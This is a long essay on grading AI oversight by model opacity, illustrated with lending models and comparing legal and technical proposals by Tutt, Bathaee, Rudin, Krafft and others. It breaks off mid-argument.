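# Grading AI oversight by opacity: should less interpretable methods face stronger scrutiny?

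## What does it mean to grade oversight by opacity?

Grading oversight by opacity means reviewing an AI system more strictly the harder it is to understand how it works. A regulator would consider the system's method as well as what it is used for, so she would scrutinize a bank that refuses loans with a neural network more closely than one that refuses the same loans by adding up points on a printed table. Legal scholars have proposed grading systems this way, and some laws and supervisory rules already do so in part.

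Lending is a convenient example of what a ranking by opacity compares, because lenders use old and new methods for the same decision. US lenders must also explain denials. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them.

### One loan, three methods

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who recently fell far behind on a debt and is using 53 percent of her available credit.

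Suppose first that it used a points scorecard, a table in which each row gives the points for a band of some characteristic, such as "uses 50 to 60 percent of available credit". *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how the points are calculated. Analysts give each band a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio between the share of past defaulters in the band and the share of repayers in it. If 20 percent of defaulters and 10 percent of repayers fall in the band, its weight of evidence is ln(0.20/0.10), about 0.69. A regression then fits a coefficient for each characteristic, and multiplying that coefficient by the band's weight of evidence gives the points. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes a simpler design that allows only small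 whole-number weights, for instance from −5 to 5, and penalises every extra characteristic that the score uses.

A reviewer can redo this sum by hand, see which row counted most against the applicant, and object to that row. She cannot tell from the table whether it was built from borrowers like this applicant. The table is also crude. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that 85 percent utilisation gets the same weight of evidence in a clean fifteen-year credit file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments.

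Boosted trees avoid that crudeness. Each tree is a short series of yes/no questions (is utilisation above 40 percent? is the oldest account younger than four years?) that ends in a number. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model's output is the sum of the numbers the trees give an applicant. Boosted trees can rank borrowers by risk better than a plain regression. On a set of Taiwanese default data, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports about 0.72 for a plain regression and about 0.775 for boosted trees, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

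The reviewer no longer has the table. She can read any single tree, but there may be hundreds, and utilisation appears in many of them, at different cut-offs and after different earlier splits. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes one common tally, the number of times the trees split on a feature. That count doesn't show whether higher utilisation makes a client look riskier or safer.

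So the lender needs a second procedure to produce its reasons. One option is to take applicants who narrowly passed, swap parts of the refused applicant's record into theirs in every possible order, and average the changes in score. With six groups of characteristics and 50 comparison applicants, that takes 3,200 runs of the model. Sudjianto and Burakov did this in a simulation for an applicant like the one above. Her delinquency was the leading reason when she was compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but with the same record and the same model, the leading reason became her use of credit when she was compared with people who passed with delinquency histories closer to hers.

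The same switch could happen with a scorecard as with the trees, because the gap on each row depends on whose points the reviewer subtracts. But with a scorecard, she can do the subtraction herself and see why the answer changed.

The third method, a neural network, passes the applicant's details through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. The reviewer can print out every weight, but past the first layer no weight belongs to utilisation or to delinquency, so the reviewer has no row to object to and no individual tree to read. The lender again has to get its reasons from a separate procedure.

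The order of the last two methods is less certain than it looks. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) compared a network with four hidden layers (of 4, 4, 6 and 8 units) with ten boosted trees up to six questions deep. The network was 0.68 percent more accurate, but the paper recommended the trees, partly because they are more interpretable. Yet with ten inputs and one output, a network of that shape has 159 adjustable numbers, while ten trees of that depth can have 640 end points. The type of method alone therefore doesn't determine which model a given reviewer would find easier to follow.

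### Four terms

Opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot find out how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. A black box is the extreme case, where the person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system works. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works.

A post-hoc explanation, like the ranked reasons above, is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not match what the model did. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes the same distinction, listing scorecards among the intrinsically interpretable methods and treating techniques for explaining black boxes separately. The distinction matters for oversight because lenders often attach a post-hoc tool to an opaque model and present the pair as explainable. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate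 how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Kanziga and colleagues cite tests in which such explanations changed materially after small changes to the data or the sampling. Adding SHAP to boosted trees leaves the trees unchanged and gives the reviewer an explanation to check as well as the model.

### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

In *How the Machine Thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code or a regression table. The third comes from machine learning itself, because trained models large enough to be useful work in ways that don't match how people reason.

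In *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, divides opacity into proprietary, complex and natural kinds. Proprietary opacity is the corporate form of Burrell's secrecy. Complex opacity overlaps with her category of illiteracy but focuses on the system rather than the reader. Many people may have patched such a system over the years, and it takes a specialist to untangle. Natural opacity is the kind found in machine learning, as with the Go program AlphaGo, whose programmers could not explain how it arrived at its strategies. Chesterman draws these distinctions for a practical reason. A court can order an owner to disclose and can call experts to deal with complexity, but neither helps much when even experts with full access cannot follow the model.

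His leading case shows that a program can be secret even when its method is fairly simple. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing a high-risk rating from a program called COMPAS. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had reached the rating, because the company that made it treats the algorithm as a trade secret. Yet the COMPAS manual describes the score for violent reoffending as an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. Judged by its method, COMPAS would rank as fairly transparent, much closer to a scorecard than to AlphaGo.

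A system's opacity therefore depends on who is examining it. The developer of a lending scorecard can follow all of it, and so can an auditor with access. The loan officer may see only the total score, and the applicant sees only a letter. The developer of a neural network has less of an advantage over the applicant. She can rerun the model with altered inputs as often as she likes, which the applicant cannot, but she has no scoring table to read either. A ranking of systems by opacity has to specify whose view it uses, and there are at least these four to choose from.

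People arguing about machine learning usually judge opacity by what a well-equipped expert could understand. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) imagine an expert who has the documentation, the training data and the logs, and argue that even she would struggle to show how a complex model reached a harmful decision. This standard excludes opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and leaves only Burrell's mismatch. The resulting rating may therefore have little to do with what an applicant can find out.

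### The parts of a scheme

Every scheme of this kind needs an opacity scale, a ladder of oversight intensity and a rule that connects them.

The scale can be a list of categories, as in the ranking of algorithms that the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed, or a score. Kanziga and colleagues supply a score that is simple enough to try out. Their lending model starts from a regression and lets boosted trees correct it, and for each applicant they compute

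ρ = |p| / (|p| + |c|)

where p is the probability from the regression and c is the weighted correction from the trees. They count a decision as fully interpretable when ρ is at least 0.9, partially interpretable from 0.7 up to 0.9, and "ML-driven" below 0.7. If the regression puts an applicant's chance of default at 0.40 and the trees add 0.10, ρ is 0.8. If the regression gives 0.10 and the trees add the same 0.10, ρ is 0.5, in the most opaque band.

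If the same model predicts repayment instead of default, the second applicant's numbers become 0.90 and −0.10, ρ rises to 0.9, and her decision counts as fully interpretable. Kanziga and colleagues flag this dependence on labelling and call the cut-offs indicative, but it still complicates their main finding. On survey data from four East African countries, where the model predicted who had a bank account, the share of rural people in the ML-driven band was 18 percentage points higher than the share of urban people. The formula alone tends to give a low ρ to people with a low predicted chance of having an account, so it may account for part of that gap.

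Oversight can range from light to strict. At the lightest level, a lender might only have to keep a written description of its model. Stricter measures include testing, validation by an independent team, approval before use, continuous monitoring and wider liability, and the strictest is prohibition.

The connecting rule gets the least attention, though it decides a good deal. There are four common forms, here in invented lending versions:

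- With a gate, any lender whose model falls in the most opaque band needs the supervisor's approval before using it, and no other lender does.
- With a sum of points, a model collects 0 to 3 for opacity, 0 to 3 for the size of the loans and 0 to 3 for the number of applicants, and a total of 6 triggers independent validation.
- With a matrix, each pairing of opacity and possible harm has its own level, so that a neural network might need only testing when it sets overdraft limits and prior approval when it decides on mortgages.
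- With a shifted burden of proof, an applicant sues over a refusal that nobody can reconstruct, and the court presumes that the lender was at fault unless the lender shows otherwise.

The gate and the points can give opposite results for the same two lenders. Under the points, a scorecard for large loans to many people scores 0 + 3 + 3 and goes to validation, while a neural network for small loans to few people scores 3 + 1 + 1 and does not. The gate requires approval only for the network. The burden-of-proof rule applies later than the others, since it requires nothing of the lender until someone is harmed and complains. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list reversed burdens of proof and rebuttable presumptions among the remedies that scholars have proposed for victims of AI systems, and they work through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools.

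The main alternative is use-based grading, which sets oversight by what a system is for and the harm it could do, whatever its method. The European Union's AI Act mostly works this way. The scorecard, the trees and the network would all face the same review, because they all decide on the same loan. A pure opacity scale would review a network that recommends films more strictly than a scorecard that refuses mortgages. Hardly anyone would want that, and points and matrices avoid it by also taking use into account.

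### More scrutiny, or no use at all

People who worry about opaque systems tend to conflate the claim that such systems need more scrutiny with the claim that nobody should use them at all, at least for certain decisions. The reasons behind the two claims differ, although they sound like mild and strong versions of the same idea and a graded system of oversight can include both.

Those who call for stronger scrutiny assume that reviewers can learn what they need to know without reading the model, as they do in medicine. Chesterman notes that drugs reach the market on the strength of clinical trials even when it is unclear how they work. A lender could likewise argue for testing the network on past applicants, comparing its refusals with what those people went on to repay and checking the error rates for different groups. If the results were good, the lender could say that a larger test had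 made up for the network's opacity.

The case for prohibition rests on decisions for which a person is owed reasons, because test results don't supply those reasons. Chesterman includes court judgments among these decisions because their legitimacy depends on reasoning that the public can follow. For naturally opaque systems, he leaves open whether to look for new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines out of some decisions. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of a software-generated score in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that other factors supported the score, which was "not determinative". As Chesterman recounts in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the court also required a written warning in future cases about the software's secrecy and limited accuracy.

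Tshilidzi Marwala's *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, May 2026) shows how easily an argument slides between banning opaque systems and scrutinizing them. Marwala says that a person refused a loan for reasons nobody can state has no meaningful way to appeal, and that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust. Those claims are premises for a ban, but his remedies are technical audits, meaningful explanations and clear rules on who is responsible, which are forms of scrutiny. If the models are as unreadable as he says, it is hard to see where the meaningful explanations would come from.

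Lending falls between the drug trial and the courtroom. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons that relate to factors they actually considered or scored, but its official interpretations accept more than one way of selecting those reasons, including comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. Reviewers who think reasons chosen this way are good enough will want the network tested more rigorously, while those who don't will want it kept out of lending however well it performs in tests.

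## Who has proposed ranking AI methods this way, and how do the rankings work?

Some proposals would test opaque systems more strictly, and others would bar them from certain decisions. The proposals also differ on who would rate a system and when. A regulator could rate it before it goes on sale, a court could rate it after someone has suffered harm, or the seller could be required to build a simpler rival and compare the two.

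### Approval before sale

Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), proposed a US federal agency that would approve some software before anyone could sell it, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. Tutt was a Department of Justice lawyer but wrote it in a personal capacity. Like Chesterman, he uses drug trials as the model for testing what nobody fully understands.

The agency could begin by sorting algorithms into types. Tutt names three criteria: how hard an algorithm's outputs are to predict, how hard they are to explain, and how much general intelligence the algorithm has. His sample scale runs as follows:

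- Type 0, "White Box": the algorithm is entirely deterministic, a set of instructions fixed in advance.
- Type 1, "Grey Box": it is not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain the parts that vary.
- Type 2, "Black Box": it has emergent properties that make it difficult or impossible to predict or explain.
- Type 3, "Sentient": it can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence.
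- Type 4, "Singularity": it is capable of recursive self-improvement.

Two chess programs that Tutt describes illustrate the contrast. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions using more than 8,000 features, most of which its programmers created and weighted by hand. Giraffe learned to judge positions by playing against itself for 72 hours. Tutt doesn't assign either program a type, but Deep Blue presumably belongs near the white-box end of his scale and Giraffe among the black boxes.

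Only the "most opaque, complex, and dangerous types" would face any scrutiny, and the vast majority of algorithms would be exempt. Tutt lists powers that the agency could use but doesn't assign a particular duty to each type. The powers range from having outsiders certify a program's code or training data, through requiring disclosures like those that companies make to securities regulators, up to requiring approval before use. Approval could be conditional. For example, a driving program might be legal only on highways.

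One of his sample standards would require a self-driving car to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even a fleet with no fatal accidents would need to drive about 265 million miles to show that, though nobody would need to understand the software.

The bottom of Tutt's scale doesn't always match interpretability, because Tutt defines Type 0, the "white box", by determinism. A lender's trained neural network always gives the same application the same score, so it fits the definition even though nobody can interpret it. Every parent can understand a lottery for school places, but the draw is random, so the lottery can't rank better than Type 1.

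Elsewhere, Tutt describes ordinary programs as ones whose outputs the programmer anticipated and whose errors the programmer can trace back through the instructions. That is a better test for Type 0 than determinism, and it would exclude the trained network. It would also exclude some software that involves no learning, such as the heavily patched systems that Chesterman calls complex, whose behaviour can surprise their maintainers.

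The top of the scale is harder to fix, since Types 3 and 4 depend on what a system can do rather than how opaque it is. In a Turing test, a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a program. A language model that passed would move from Type 2 to Type 3 even though its weights were no harder to read. If researchers then found a way to trace how it produced its answers, it would stay in Type 3 because it could still pass the test.

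Tutt had reason to include capability, since a more capable system could do more damage. But the scale accounts for danger only at the top. A program that recommends films and a program that steers a car can both be Type 2. The agency would have to distinguish them by purpose, and Tutt gives no rule for combining purpose with type. Boosted trees fall into a gap in the scale because they are neither easy to explain nor nearly impossible to explain.

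### Liability after the harm

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, starts from the problem that many American laws depend on what a defendant intended or could foresee. In a commodities trading case, for example, a court held that a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a "conscious object" of influencing prices, and that merely knowing prices might move was not enough.

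Suppose a trader tells a learning program to maximise profit. The program may learn to move the market by placing orders and withdrawing them before anyone fills them, which is known as spoofing. If neither the trader nor the court can find out why the program did this, nobody can prove that the trader intended it, so the law would be weakest when the software is hardest to understand.

Bathaee, a lawyer who also has a computer science degree, wants courts to adjust these tests according to how transparent the system is and how closely a person supervises it. Applied to the trader, his four combinations work roughly like this:

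- If the program is transparent and closely supervised, the existing tests apply. The trader could see what the program was doing, so a court can ask about his intent in the usual way.
- If it is a black box but closely supervised, the court asks whether he was justified in relying on it. A trader who watches the program place and cancel orders again and again, and does nothing, may count as wilfully blind.
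- If it is transparent but runs with little supervision, the plaintiff no longer has to prove intent. Negligence is enough, as it can be for an employer who hires or supervises someone carelessly.
- If it is a black box and runs with little supervision, the trader bears the risks that come from its opacity. He can be liable for having deployed it at all, even if he neither intended nor foresaw the harm.

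Bathaee would change the test for causation as well as the test for intent. A court normally asks whether a defendant could have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred. When an opaque system runs by itself, the court would instead ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of letting such a system do so, which is much easier to prove. He calls this a question of "conceivability".

Bathaee would also shift the burden of proof to the defendant in cases where the defendant needed a good reason for its actions. For example, a monopolist may have to give a business reason for refusing to deal with a rival. If it left that decision to a black box, the court would presume that it had no sufficient reason beyond the system's past accuracy, and the company would have to prove otherwise. Legislators can write such presumptions into statutes, but his would work through tests that courts already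 use.

#### Why Bathaee rejects two simpler rules

A regulator could instead set minimum levels of transparency. Bathaee thinks this could amount to a ban on whole classes of AI, because he doubts that developers can make powerful methods more readable on demand and expects the methods to become more complex. He also objects that regulators would end up making design decisions they lack the expertise to make. He worries about small firms too, and compares such a regime to the rules for opening a US bank, which can take a year or more and needs permission from at least two regulators.

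His own scheme also grades systems by transparency, but unlike the approach he objects to, it doesn't require anyone to get permission. A firm may use the most opaque model available, provided it accepts a weaker position in court if something goes wrong.

The other simple rule is strict liability, under which whoever makes or uses a system pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. Bathaee argues that this works when a manufacturer can foresee how its product will injure people, and so can take precautions or buy suitable insurance, but that the maker of a black box can't foresee this. He thinks strict liability would mostly discourage small firms, while companies with large balance sheets would take the risk.

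This argument is in tension with the harshest part of his scheme. When an AI system runs without supervision in a dangerous setting, such as a medical procedure or a highly interconnected market, Bathaee would hold its creator or user liable under a rule that he admits is "functionally equivalent" to strict liability. Yet the system is just as unpredictable in these settings, and insurance just as hard to price. His best defence is that a firm can avoid this rule by adding supervision. But a supervisor who can't understand the system's decisions may only be able to approve its output, in which case the firm gains legal protection without making anyone much safer.

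#### Where the scale is unclear

Bathaee's text and his table also disagree about autonomous systems. In the table, a lightly supervised system gets the negligence standard if it is transparent and the broader liability if it is a black box. The text doesn't mention transparency in either case. It applies the negligence standard to systems that are "autonomous but supervised" and the harsher test of whether anyone should have deployed the system to those that are autonomous and unsupervised.

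The discrepancy would matter for a transparent trading program that runs unattended overnight. If the table is right, the program's owner would face a negligence claim and could defend himself by showing that he had tested it carefully. If the text is right, a court would ask only whether deploying the program at all was reasonable. The table is probably the better guide, because Bathaee's longer discussion of autonomous systems treats transparent ones and black boxes differently.

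Courts would also have to decide what counts as a black box. Bathaee calls a black box strong if nobody can work out how it reached a decision or even rank its inputs by importance. He calls it weak if experts can get a loose ranking by probing it. By that definition, the lender's boosted trees and neural network are both weak, because an expert can loosely rank their inputs by changing them and rerunning the models. Bathaee says the distinction affects how badly the legal tests fail, but his table has a single column for both kinds.

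One of Bathaee's reasons for calling a method opaque also applies to interpretable methods. A support vector machine separates two groups by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With height and weight as the only inputs, the simplest kind of boundary is a line on a graph, but with 17 or 1,000 inputs nobody can picture it, and Bathaee concludes that such a model is a black box. A scorecard with 17 characteristics also separates applicants by a boundary in 17 dimensions, which the reviewer can't picture, but she can still read the points row by row.

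### No black box where a readable model does as well

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, uses only two ranks in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A model is either interpretable or a black box, and secret models count as black boxes. She asks readers to consider a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

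Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. She reports that the two models have similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data.

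Under Rudin's rule, a court could not use COMPAS as long as it stayed secret. She suggests that selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, so its owner could comply by publishing the formula, while a lender with a neural network would have to replace the model.

A regulator would need to decide what "equally well" means. CORELS shows how to put a number on the exchange between simplicity and accuracy. It looks for the list of rules that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

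share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Whoever runs CORELS chooses λ, the amount by which each extra rule must reduce the error rate. If λ is 0.01, a list of 3 rules that gets 34 percent of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, while a list of 10 rules that gets 30 percent wrong scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. CORELS would select the shorter list because its score is lower, even though it makes more mistakes. With λ at 0.001, it would select the longer one.

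Rudin's rule contains no such number. On the Taiwanese data that Kanziga and colleagues used, boosted trees beat the plain regression by about 0.055. A lender whose only alternative is that regression may keep its trees if "the same level of performance" allows no difference, but not if the regulator tolerates a gap of 0.06. Rudin would expect a better interpretable model to close most of the gap. She says she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, though how much accuracy simpler models lose is disputed.

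It is also hard to prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin says that checking every possible list of rules could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset, although CORELS used mathematical shortcuts to solve the Florida problem in under a minute. A company that fails to find a simple model may just have searched badly. In her proposal, Rudin puts the burden of proof on the company but doesn't specify how thoroughly it must search.

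Her second proposal avoids this problem by dropping the ban. Any company that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers and critics could then judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the opacity, and the company would at least have to try the interpretable methods.

But the company would build both models, and it would have little reason to build the simple one well. Rudin criticizes a well-known chart of accuracy against interpretability on similar grounds, asking whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. A company could file that comparison and technically meet her reporting duty. She expects the risk of criticism to keep companies honest, but that requires critics with the data and time to build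 a better simple model themselves.

Both proposals also depend on the word "interpretable", and Rudin declines to give one definition that covers every case. She says that interpretability depends on the field, and she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones that are only "lightly constrained", for instance by having their output rise whenever a certain input rises. Most people would accept the Florida rules as interpretable. But a lender could also train a model made of several hundred boosted trees, constrain it to always treat higher credit use as riskier, and claim that it falls on the spectrum.

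Rudin says that applying her rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society. She suggests paying the creators of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public, because a seller can hardly charge for each prediction once customers can work it out by hand.

### Letting the stakes limit opacity

Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, sort uses of automated decision systems into classes according to what could go wrong. The class then determines how much of the system's working may stay hidden.

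A system's class depends on the harm that its bad decisions could do, including small harms that add up over many people, and on the scope for agency loss. Economists use that term for the gap between what someone acting on your behalf does and what you could legitimately expect. People are more exposed to agency loss when they can't switch to another provider, as with a decision by the state, and when they can't judge the system's performance from the results they see. Krafft and colleagues add that the scope for it also grows when a system is complex enough to behave unpredictably, or when no human reconsiders its decisions.

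They illustrate five classes:

- Class 0 covers harmless uses, such as a service that picks clothes for customers who can send them back. Competition is enough to keep the provider in line.
- Class 1 covers uses whose small harms accumulate, such as the placement of search advertisements. Operators disclose general information, and outsiders test the system as a black box by comparing its inputs with its outputs.
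- Class 2 covers serious harm, as when a company uses a system to select job applicants. Reviewers check that the system pursues acceptable objectives, for example by testing whether it meets a fairness requirement.
- Class 3 covers severe harm, as in cancer diagnosis. Auditors examine the training data, the learning procedure and the measure of quality, and they must be able to trace individual decisions. Regulators may allow only models that people can interpret.
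- Class 4 covers uses that society finds unacceptable even with safeguards. Krafft and colleagues mention lethal autonomous weapons as a controversial case.

For Tutt, a method's opacity is a reason it may need strict review. In Krafft and colleagues' design, high stakes lead to strict review, which leaves less room for an opaque method. They don't assign bank loans to a class, but a refused loan looks most like a rejected job application. In Class 2, the lender could keep its neural network if tests showed that the network treated groups of applicants fairly. In Class 3, the lender might have to give it up.

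The reversal is only partial, because complexity helps to set the class. A lender that replaced its scorecard with a neural network would increase the scope for agency loss, which could move it from Class 2 to Class 3. There it could face a requirement to use interpretable models, which the network would fail.

The limit on opacity has also become less strict. The classes come from Krafft and Zweig's *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), an expert report for the federation of German consumer organisations. Its heading for Class 3 is "Nur Nachvollziehbare ADM-Systeme", which means that only decision systems whose workings people can follow are allowed. The later article, which cites Rudin on this point, says only that such a limit may be necessary. It also mentions research that aims to make the outputs of complex models traceable, which might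 mean that some neural networks could still be allowed.

If regulators did apply the limit strictly, it would restrict AI where accuracy matters most. Krafft and colleagues note that systems that read medical scans already miss fewer cancers than human experts do, although they raise many more false alarms and so need a human to check the positive results. If no interpretable model could match such a system, Rudin's rule would allow hospitals to use it, because the rule forbids a black box only when an equally good alternative exists. A strict Class 3 would forbid the system, and some patients' cancers would be missed because hospitals had to use a less accurate interpretable model.

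Rating the stakes is also difficult. Krafft and colleagues set no sharp thresholds between classes and say that regulators must assess each case. The 2019 report shows how wrong such an assessment can be with an example about airline seats. A survey found that 35 percent of Ryanair customers who didn't pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, compared with an average of 18 percent. This looked like a nuisance until a Royal Aeronautical Society study found that separated family members move towards each other in an evacuation and can slow everyone down. The algorithm had not changed, and rating its opacity would not have revealed the danger. Krafft and Zweig conclude that the seating system needs permanent monitoring.

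Another German proposal, described in the Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021), is a matrix by the lawyer Ferdinand Müller and the computer scientists Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner. One axis is the risk from the system itself, including its opacity, and the other is the risk from its use. A dating app that nobody can interpret scores high on the first axis and low on the second, but still gets a green rating. COMPAS scores high on both and gets red, though the designers argue that a version with far fewer than its 137 inputs could move to yellow.

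This avoids the double counting, and developers can see which kind of risk to reduce. However, the system axis combines opacity with bias in the training data and the extra risk from systems that keep learning in use. A readable scorecard built on biased data could therefore be rated about the same on this axis as a neural network built on good data, even though a reviewer would need to address them quite differently.

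### The designs compared

The designs differ as much in who does the rating as in what they rate.

| Design | Criteria | Who does the rating | Consequence | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Predictability, explainability and general intelligence, with danger considered separately | A federal agency | No scrutiny for most algorithms; up to approval before sale for the riskiest | A gate, with no stated way to weigh opacity against danger |
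| Bathaee | Transparency and human supervision | A court, after the harm | Easier proof of intent and causation as both decline | A matrix, with a shifted burden of proof for some unsupervised black boxes |
| Rudin | Whether the model is interpretable, and whether an interpretable rival performs as well | Mainly the organisation that sells or introduces the model | A ban on the black box, or a duty to report the rival's accuracy | A gate that depends on a comparison, with the burden on the organisation |
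| Krafft and colleagues | Possible harm and scope for agency loss, which includes complexity | Regulators, probably with help from outside bodies | From no special duties to full audits, possible limits on opaque models, and prohibition | A matrix in which higher classes allow less opacity |
| Weizenbaum Institute | Risk from the system, including opacity, and risk from its use | No particular body | A green, yellow or red rating that points to ways of reducing the risk | A matrix in which low stakes can outweigh high opacity |

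## Why would a less interpretable method deserve more scrutiny?

The proposals for ranking AI methods offer different remedies partly because opacity causes several problems. It can hide errors, make a system hard to predict, and leave people unable to contest decisions. Someone also has to pay to find out what the system does. Some of these problems justify closer scrutiny of opaque methods, while others justify only better testing.

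### Hidden errors

The simplest argument concerns mistakes that reviewers miss:

1. Reviewers find some of a model's errors by reading it and others by testing it.
2. They can't read an opaque model, so they catch a smaller share of its errors before those errors do harm.
3. Oversight should be stricter where more harm would otherwise get through.
4. So, for the same use, an opaque model should face stricter oversight than a transparent one.

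The expected undetected harm per decision is p(1 − d)L, where p is the error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and L is the loss from an error they miss. In an invented example, a transparent model gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors. An opaque model gets 1.5 percent wrong, but reviewers catch 30 percent.

- Transparent: 0.02 × 0.20 × L = 0.004L
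- Opaque: 0.015 × 0.70 × L = 0.0105L

Over 100,000 decisions, the transparent model makes 2,000 errors, of which 400 go undetected. The opaque model makes fewer errors, 1,500, but 1,050 of them go undetected, more than two and a half times as many.

This result depends on the difference in d between the two models. If reviewers caught 30 percent of the errors in both, the opaque model would be safer, at 0.0105L against 0.014L. The two would be equally safe if better testing raised the opaque model's d from 30 to about 73 percent. The argument therefore rests on the assumption that people find more errors in a model they can read, which researchers have tested in experiments.

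The stakes can matter far more than d. Suppose the transparent model decides on mortgages, with L = 100, and the opaque one recommends films, with L = 1. The undetected harm is then 0.4 per decision for the mortgage model and 0.0105 for the film model. A regulator with time to review only one should choose the mortgage model, even though it is easier to interpret.

Reading a model does sometimes reveal problems that testing would miss. Researchers who trained models on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia found that asthma appeared to lower patients' risk of death. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A test on the same hospitals' records would have confirmed the prediction, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered people with asthma. The researchers preferred a less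 accurate model to a neural network because they could see and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

#### The comparison with drugs

Chesterman's comparison with drugs is a common answer to this argument. Doctors use aspirin and lithium because the results are good. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood.

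A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it were developing more cancer than the control group. A reviewer who trusts a model because its reasoning seems sensible could be making the same mistake as the surgeons.

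Some writers go further and call putting interpretability ahead of accuracy in medicine a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a system can't save patients if their doctors ignore it. But this is mainly a reason to build interpretable systems, and it doesn't show that regulators should review less interpretable ones more strictly.

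Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque systems with a theory called computational reliabilism. According to this theory, people are justified in believing a system's output if the system is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They needn't know how it works. For instance, hospital staff could trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses on four kinds of evidence:

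- Its developers have compared its results with known solutions and experimental data.
- They have checked that the results don't come from some quirk of the model.
- The methods behind it have a good record in earlier use.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a second program can make a black box transparent, since users would have to take the second program on trust. This is a fair complaint about post-hoc tools such as SHAP, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard.

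#### When reliability lapses

In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. The world can also change around an algorithm that stays the same. They imagine an algorithm that has correctly learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but five years later the algorithm still overstates how serious those patients' cancers are, and some of the patients have surgery they don't need.

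Overtreatment would be hard to notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised controlled trials would expose it, not the evidence Durán and Jongsma rely on. Similarly, a lender that wrongly refuses an applicant never sees her repay, so its records don't show the mistake. This happens with scorecards too, but a reviewer who saw that the scorecard gave points for living near the factory could at least ask whether the factory was still open.

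The drug comparison therefore sets a higher standard than it seems to. Drug companies run controlled trials, while the developer of a lending model may only check its accuracy on past records. If the owner of an opaque model ran such trials and repeated them as conditions changed, d might become as high as it is for a transparent model. Hidden errors would then give a regulator no further reason to treat the two differently. The argument supports only better testing, and more of it for opaque models.

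### Cases nobody tested

Testing helps less with situations that the testers didn't foresee:

1. Tests show how a system behaves in cases like the ones tested.
2. Once in use, the system will meet other cases.
3. A reviewer can work out beforehand what a transparent model would do in those cases, but she can only find out what an opaque one would do by running it.
4. So an opaque system needs closer supervision while it is in use.

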